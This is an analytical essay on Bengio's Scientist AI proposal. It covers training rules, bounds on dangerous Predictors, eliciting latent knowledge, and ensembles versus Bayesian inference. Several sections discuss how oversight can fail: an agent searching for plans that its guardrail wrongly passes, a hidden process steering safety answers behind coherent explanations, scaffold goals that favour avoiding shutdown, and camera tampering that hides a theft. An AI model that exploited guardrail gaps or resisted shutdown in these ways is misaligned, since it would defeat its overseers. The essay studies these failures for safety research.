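The 2026 design therefore trains the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. Training may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers would have. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If people later record the effects of those answers, they can include the records in the data for a new training run.

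This rule applies to developers as well as algorithms. Bengio and colleagues rule out, for example, a company trying several saved versions of a network and keeping the one customers like best, because that selects for effects on the world even if those effects aren't part of the training code.

Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the AI publishes a forecast of 10%, and a 90% chance if it publishes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so a Predictor that could choose between them would be steering events. In the 2026 design, the scaffold makes this choice. The scaffold is ordinary code around the Predictor, and it must follow explicit rules that people can audit. It might, for example, publish the forecast that leads to less harm. The scaffold also runs the guardrail.

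Bengio and colleagues try to state the training rule mathematically. Roughly, training should proceed the same way if one swaps future outcomes that the prior treats as interchangeable. They illustrate the underlying symmetry with a number that moves left or right at random, where published forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor that respects left-right symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore protects against only some goals, and Bengio and colleagues have not worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

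### What the accuracy results establish

The Predictor is trained to match the exact posterior for a fixed set of data, and it gets closer with more compute, not more data. Bengio and colleagues also use this posterior to judge whether a deployed Predictor is safe, so they can ask how well training minimises the error instead of whether the network will generalise from its training data, which is the usual question. They still have to assume convergence, because training may not find the perfect solution even though the objective has only one.

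Proposition 4.14 concerns confident mistakes. The Predictor fails in this sense if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. Every such failure is an error of more than 0.05, so if the share of questions with errors that large goes to zero, the share of failures does too. The proof is correct, but the result follows almost immediately from the assumption of convergence.

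Proposition 4.16 covers observable statements whose truth follows from the data. The Predictor sorts them into true, false and unknown. As data and compute both grow, its error rate approaches that of an exact posterior with unlimited data. Most statements cannot be settled this way, but a guardrail only needs a judgment of whether a statement's posterior probability is above or below a threshold. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that the Predictor can still make that judgment for these statements, as long as it leaves a margin for error.

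In Appendix A, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the real system becomes safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the posterior and a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment safe. The condition on the guardrail is demanding because small risks can add up over many answers, as they did in the bandit experiment. If each of 1,000 answers raised the natural log of the odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues leave it to developers to show that each deployment meets this condition.

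### The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor

Training might stop at a dangerous Predictor long before it reaches the limit. Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor, whereas the 2024 bounds concerned the harm from a single action.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, relative to never answering, by more than a set limit. These odds come from the exact posterior, so a danger that nobody could infer from the data does not count.

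The theorem sorts Predictors into bands with nearly the same training error, or loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random initial weights. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step. Then

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The following numbers are invented.

| Loss band | Dangerous share among random networks | Factor by which training multiplies it | Dangerous share after training |
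|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10^(−12) | 10 | 10^(−11) |
| Middle | 10^(−13) | 1,000 | 10^(−10) |
| Low | 10^(−15) | 100 | 10^(−13) |

Here R_shell is 10^(−12) and C_bad is 1,000, so the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. The bound holds because the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average over the bands is also at most that.

Bengio and colleagues prove that multiplying these two numbers gives a bound. They assume that C_bad is finite, and they argue without proof that both numbers are small. If C_bad were 10^12 in this example, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

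The argument for a small R_shell is that some harms require many errors that fit together. For example, a mental-health chatbot might gradually do severe damage to 100 users only if its guardrail erred at 100 critical moments for each user. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is a poor assumption here because the same weights produce every answer. A network that has wrongly learned that affectionate messages are harmless could make all 10,000 errors for that reason alone. If one network in a hundred learned this, the dangerous share would be 1%.

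In the interview, Bengio explained the guarantee by asking how much evil a randomly initialised network could do. It could do very little, but that is because nearly all random networks are incompetent and have a high loss. R_shell also covers the low-loss bands, where a random network would have to be about as accurate as a trained one. Such networks are too rare to find by drawing weights at random. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee needs the stronger claim that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss.

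They argue that C_bad should be small because training that ignores consequences has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. Any concentration would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something that training does respond to. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards outcomes, but it doesn't quantify the danger, and nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

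The bound also has no term that shrinks with compute. C_bad has to cover every training step, so for a given network the bound is the same after a day of training as after a year. The 2026 paper's claim that more compute brings more safety depends on the convergence assumed in Appendix A.

### Whether a predictor would stay a predictor

The simplest objection is that people will turn the Predictor into an agent. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this loop and proposes guardrails, security measures and laws against it. Guardrails are little help if the person who wants the agent can switch them off, so the protection depends on who controls access.

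Another objection is that good prediction requires goal-directed work. A scientist decides which experiments to run and which lines of thought to follow, and predicting a skilled strategist requires working out good strategies. Bengio replies that drawing the best conclusions from existing data is a separate task from gathering more. The scaffold can gather data by choosing experiments for the information they should yield, with a guardrail to reject harmful ones. He also argues that a system can model a liar without lying, much as a climate model's forecast doesn't depend on what people do with it.

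The comparison with a climate model is only partly reassuring, because a climate model contains nothing that can plan, while a Predictor that forecasts human strategy well would contain something that can. The 2025 paper argues that explanations with hidden agendas would be at a disadvantage, since "agentic instructions" would make them longer and so lower their prior. This argument does not directly apply to a network that has itself learned to pursue a hidden agenda. For that case, the 2026 paper relies on dangerous Predictors being rare.

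Scaffolding can also give the system goals that the Predictor lacks. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not, and they require its goals to be explicit and auditable. This requirement addresses goals that nobody chose, but not the 2025 paper's own warning that innocent goals can lead to harmful subgoals. If avoiding shutdown would help achieve the scaffold's goal, an honest Predictor will predict this, and the guardrail has to stop the plan.

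Bengio nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that he could build a capable agent with the same kind of safety guarantee. The agent would ask the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He recognises that a separately trained agent could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, a search through 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that it passes. He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, having it estimate its own uncertainty, and training it so that the agent does not exploit areas where the guardrail is unsure.

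This would help with mistakes that the network can recognise as likely, but not with a missing mode, where the network is confidently wrong. Bengio said the guarantee does not depend on the uncertainty estimates, but the paper he and his colleagues published in July 2026 covers only the Predictor and leaves the design of an agent to later work.

### LawZero, and the race against time

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. By the time of the interview it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and he expected negotiations with governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions soon. He thinks this is enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

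LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about ten billion weights from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to continue training a larger existing model with the Scientist AI objective and measure whether deception falls as training goes on. Bengio said that most of the openly available models his team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after any further training, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. This makes it harder to show that Scientist AI training doesn't reduce ability. The July 2026 paper contains no experiments and lists empirical validation as future work.

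Wiblin suggested to Bengio that using Scientist AI to monitor an ordinary model would roughly double the cost, since someone would have to train two models. Bengio broadly agreed, though he thinks a guardrail could cost less because it specialises in predicting harm. A Scientist AI agent would replace the ordinary model, and he expects it to cost about as much, since only the objective and the preparation of the data would change. He also expects it to be more capable, because it has to reason in steps that the Predictor can check. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would surely invest in a method that gave them better models. Bengio answered that they had not yet seen the mathematics, and that competition keeps them mostly focused on small improvements to what they already do.

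The harder objection is that Scientist AI will come too late. According to Wiblin, many safety researchers think that if patching current systems could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, that would be worth four times as much as removing the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should do both, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is too high to leave a promising approach untried. He also plans to produce something useful at each stage, beginning with a guardrail made by retraining an existing model, which could allow time to develop the later stages.

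This is a good argument for funding the work, since it costs little compared with what AI companies spend. But the version that could be ready soon lacks the mathematical guarantee, because Bengio's proofs require training from scratch. He thinks this version will "probably" be fine anyway, and expects the agent to take years rather than months.

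## Whether Bayesian inference would reveal hidden harm: critics and defenders

Bengio's guardrail needs a probability of harm from every hypothesis it considers. The 2024 theorems take these probabilities as given, and the water utility's table listed them. In online discussions of the February 2024 post, several critics argued that nearly all the difficulty is in getting such a number out of a capable model, and that better probabilistic inference doesn't make this easier. Some also doubted that a posterior would work better than an ensemble, which compares or combines the predictions of a handful of separately trained networks.

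### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and makes the camera show the same video, with the diamond still in place. To predict the video in the second case, the network must have computed that someone would tamper with the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means extracting that information from inside the network, since the predicted video doesn't show it.

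The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and to train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would get a perfect score on these cases. A "direct translator" translates the network's own representation of events into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

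The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one way to tell the two apart, using pairs of situations with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with the diamond gone. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so training can reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason.

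Bengio's hypotheses can have the same gap. A program that fits the utility's data might correctly predict every sensor reading in the pipes yet contain no variable that anyone could identify as a person's death. The utility could sample a thousand such programs from the posterior and be unable to read any of them. One critic therefore wanted to see readable models that let people predict text much better than they otherwise could, and thought this would be valuable even if the probabilistic inference failed. Another asked how anyone would distinguish a model that is rightly confident in an action's safety, for reasons no human understands, from one that falsely reports the same confidence.

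### Harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this problem with two hypotheses. Under one, the harm variable in the data equals 1 when harm has occurred, and under the other, when someone has recorded harm. They otherwise make the same predictions. As long as the records are accurate, each observation has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

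Suppose the utility's AI learns about deaths from a health register, and the two hypotheses start with equal probability. After a million correct entries, they are still equally probable. Then the chemical kills someone and the register omits the death. If the "occurred" hypothesis gave a missing entry a probability of 0.01 and the "recorded" hypothesis gave it 0.99, the odds are now 99 to 1 in favour of the "recorded" hypothesis, which is wrong.

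More compute cannot fix this, because the exact posterior has the same defect. While the register works, the relative weight of the two hypotheses depends only on the prior. If the "occurred" hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than its rival, it has about a millionth of the rival's weight and almost no effect on a guardrail that averages over hypotheses.

The worst-case rule does better here than averaging. With a small enough α, the credible set very probably contains both hypotheses until the recording first fails. If the "occurred" hypothesis also counts tampering with the register as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But this may require an α so low that the guardrail rejects almost everything new. The rule also doesn't help when the register fails by accident.

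### Acting cautiously across many readings of harm

Defenders of the proposal replied that the guardrail only has to include the right reading of "harm" among those it considers, without identifying which one is right, and reject an action if the result would be harmful under any plausible reading. The guardrail could then safely consider the human simulator's reading, as long as it also considers the direct translator's.

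Critics pointed out that earlier researchers had tried the same approach with uncertain reward functions, and that the hard part is choosing which interpretations the AI must respect. An AI that respects every conceivable interpretation is safe but useless. A shorter list has to include the correct interpretation and still permit useful work, and finding such a list may be no easier than finding the correct interpretation directly.

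In the water utility example, "someone dies" could mean that a person dies of poisoning within a year, that a person dies earlier than they otherwise would have, or that a doctor attributes a death to the water. Respecting all three readings rules out little. But another possible reading is "someone who drank the water dies", and respecting it would mean supplying no water at all, since everyone dies eventually. Caution across readings works well for ambiguities that people can list and sort, but badly for a harm that nobody thought to describe.

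One defender proposed narrower specifications, such as a rule that the AI never tampers with a particular sensor. Engineers can show that a bridge will survive a given earthquake without modelling the whole climate, and a model of the human body might similarly show whether a chemical is safe to swallow. Developers could also train a network to predict the variables in the definition of harm directly. A critic answered that people can label only the cases they can judge, which brings back the human simulator problem.

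The defender accepted that such a network is reliable only in situations similar to its training data, but argued that this might be enough. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play. Developers could train a network on the rules, estimate how often it gets them wrong, and use it to check that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves. The program may use a new strategy, but it would still be playing by familiar rules. The argument is good where the rules stay fixed, but it helps less with a new chemical, because we don't know how the world will respond to it.

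### Asking about hidden variables in plain language

Bengio's first answer to ELK was to make the hypotheses readable. Critics agreed that readable hypotheses would help, but saw no reason why Bayesian inference would produce them, since a large Bayesian network is as opaque as any other. His later answer is to give every hidden variable a name in ordinary language. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that a variable in a traditional model gets its meaning from labelled examples, so nobody can ask about a variable that has none. In Scientist AI, a sentence gives the variable its meaning, and a network that has learned the language can interpret sentences it has never seen.

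Bengio said that this does not fully solve ELK, because the AI may know things it does not report. He claimed that people can trust its confident answers, given enough data and compute. A guardrail treats an unsure answer as a reason to refuse, so withholding knowledge would make the AI less useful but not less safe.

The argument fails if the network interprets "X is true" as "people would say X", because its confident answers can then be right about what people would say but wrong about X. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning. He suggested testing whether the variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. Such a test could expose strange meanings, but it is poorly suited to detecting this kind of human simulator, because ordinary language models learn from what people write.

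In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that Bayesian inference would disfavor giving a statement the wrong meaning. The statement "the water contains lead" has to fit measurements, complaints, denials and translations all at once, and a hidden second meaning would make the explanation longer and so less probable. This argument works where later evidence exposes human mistakes. If officials call the water safe in March and blood tests show poisoning in June, the data show that "officials say it is safe" can be true when "it is safe" is false. Harm that nobody ever detects leaves no such conflict in the data, so the argument doesn't cover it.

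### Why the 2026 guarantee does not wait for a solution

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that "ELK is not fully resolved". If the Explainer's rationale sounds good but does not support its conclusion, the Predictor's probabilities for the rationale's statements should be inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency. But the network's internal representations may include beliefs that no statement expresses. The remaining danger is that a process inside the network could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

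They argue that their guarantee covers this danger anyway. To do serious harm, the hidden process must either show up in explanations that people can audit or make many coordinated errors in the guardrail's estimates. A Predictor that makes those errors counts as dangerous whatever the cause, so Theorem 5.26 already limits the chance that training produces one.

This removes the need to read the network's beliefs but relies on the theorem's assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare and stay rare. A human simulator is a hard case for that assumption. Like the mistaken chatbot guardrail, a network that interprets "someone dies" as "someone notices a death" makes all its errors because of a single misreading. The paper's appendix acknowledges that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous but says it must be rare among networks with the same loss. Christiano and colleagues give a reason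 to doubt this, since their two reporters fit the training data equally well.

Bengio and colleagues can reply that their training objective penalises any departure from the exact posterior, even on questions without labels. That would distinguish the two networks if the posterior uses the intended meaning. They treat this as an assumption to test experimentally, with checks such as paraphrases, translations and contradictory pairs of statements.

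The paper also leaves designers to choose which event counts as harmful. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimization "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That is reasonable for a Predictor that answers questions, but an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will accept would be optimizing against the definition.

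### Whether an ensemble would do as well

The other dispute concerns the inference itself. Critics argued that training several networks from different random starting points already amounts to drawing a few samples from the posterior. The reasoning starts from a standard result, which *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) sets out. Training that minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights also minimises

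−log P(D | w) − log P(w)

where w stands for the network's weights and the penalty plays the part of the prior. A trained network is therefore at a peak of the posterior, and networks with different starting points may reach different peaks. These are not random draws in the strict sense, because nothing ensures that the networks reach each peak in proportion to its posterior weight. The same paper names keeping the members different from one another as the main difficulty with ensembles.

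If an ensemble's N networks were true random draws, the probability that all of them would miss harmful hypotheses with total posterior p would be (1 − p)^N. The lead hypothesis has a posterior of 0.02, so five networks would all miss it 90% of the time, and 100 networks would all miss it 13% of the time. Critics concluded that an ensemble misses only probabilities of harm below roughly 1/N. They added that a guardrail sensitive to smaller probabilities would also respond to alarmist hypotheses and block everything.

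The limit is weak for ensembles of realistic size. If all N networks predict no harm, one can be 95% sure that the harmful hypotheses have a posterior probability below about 3/N when N is large. That limit is 3% for 100 networks, and the exact limit for five networks is 45%. One critic recalled that ensembles commonly had about four members. Getting the limit below the utility's threshold of 0.01 would take about 300 networks, and getting it below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000, with compute rising in proportion.

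Critics had in mind a version that takes less compute, in which developers keep one large network and apply Bayesian methods only to a small reporter on top of it. A participant remembered a 2021 attempt to do this with a large language model at DeepMind, which did not improve on an ensemble, but there are no published figures to support this recollection. Reporters that share one network also share its blind spots.

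Defenders emphasised unfamiliar inputs. In their examples, a network trained to distinguish types of tank learned to distinguish night from day, and an agent trained to collect coins learned to go to the right. In each case, several patterns fitted the data, and the network put far too much weight on one. One defender thought that small ensembles do not help much with this in practice. A critic replied that a posterior would contain the same shortcuts if its prior favoured the same networks, and that if a different prior would help, developers could train ordinary networks towards it. The critic is right that exact inference cannot correct a bad prior.

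The defender also suggested that an explicit posterior might cover far more hypotheses with the same resources, have a prior that is easier to read and change, and make guarantees easier to prove. It might also make it easier to condition on improbable events, which matters most for Bengio's targeted search. Suppose the lead hypothesis had a posterior of only 0.002. An ensemble of 100 would miss it 82% of the time. With an accurate sampler that assumes harm has occurred, about half of the draws would find it. The critic did not consider most of these advantages important, but the last one directly addresses the 1/N argument, although it still depends on training a sampler that has not missed the hypothesis.

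### What the experiments compare

Recent reviews favour ensembles over the Bayesian methods that need less compute. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), networks trained by variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, concentrate on a single mode and do worse than ensembles when the data shift. It rates ensembles highly for detecting unfamiliar inputs and treats MCMC as the reference for accuracy. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ensembles are widely regarded as the best practical choice for large models, where MCMC is not feasible, but that they are not guaranteed to cover the posterior.

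A newer Bayesian design can match ensembles on ordinary prediction. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) compares this design with ensembles of 5, 50 or 100 networks. On three small datasets, the Bayesian neural network had the lower average prediction error on two (2.05 against 2.12, and 3.65 against 3.92) and the ensemble had the lower error on the third (2.26 against 2.39). All three differences are smaller than the variation between trials.

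The most relevant evidence comes from Bengio's own group. In *In-Context Parametric Inference*, Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025) trained networks to read a dataset and immediately produce either a single best set of parameters or a posterior over them. They tested both approaches on familiar data and on data from outside the assumed class of models. The single estimates generally predicted better, though the posteriors were competitive on some problems with few dimensions. The table gives some of their results on problems with 100 to 800 parameters.

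| Method | Error, linear regression | Error, nonlinear regression | Accuracy, nonlinear classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, many chains (Langevin) | 14.5 | 80.2 | 79.4% |
| MCMC, one chain (Langevin) | 23.3 | 132.3 | 73.2% |
| Amortized single estimate, using the prior | 28.1 | 96.9 | 78.3% |
| Nine amortized posteriors, best to worst | 22.9 to 32.7 | 95.7 to 300.4 | 78.6% to 64.3% |

For linear regression, the researchers could also calculate the exact posterior, which had an error of 14.5, the same as MCMC with many chains. Using the whole posterior can therefore be much better than relying on one explanation, as Bengio argues. But the amortized networks, the kind he needs, lost most of this advantage. On nonlinear regression, the best of them barely improved on the single estimate.

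The training method greatly affected how well these networks predicted. One approach trains on simulated pairs of parameters and data, which pushes the network to cover every possibility. Another trains on the network's own samples, which can leave it with only a few modes. On nonlinear regression, with the same simple family of distributions, the approach prone to missing modes had an error of 102, far lower than the 276 of the approach designed to cover them. Combining the two reduced the error slightly further, to 96.

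Mittal and colleagues compared posteriors with single estimates, not with ensembles, and measured average predictive performance. Dropping a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.002 barely lowers a network's score on that measure, even if that hypothesis is the only one that predicts a death.
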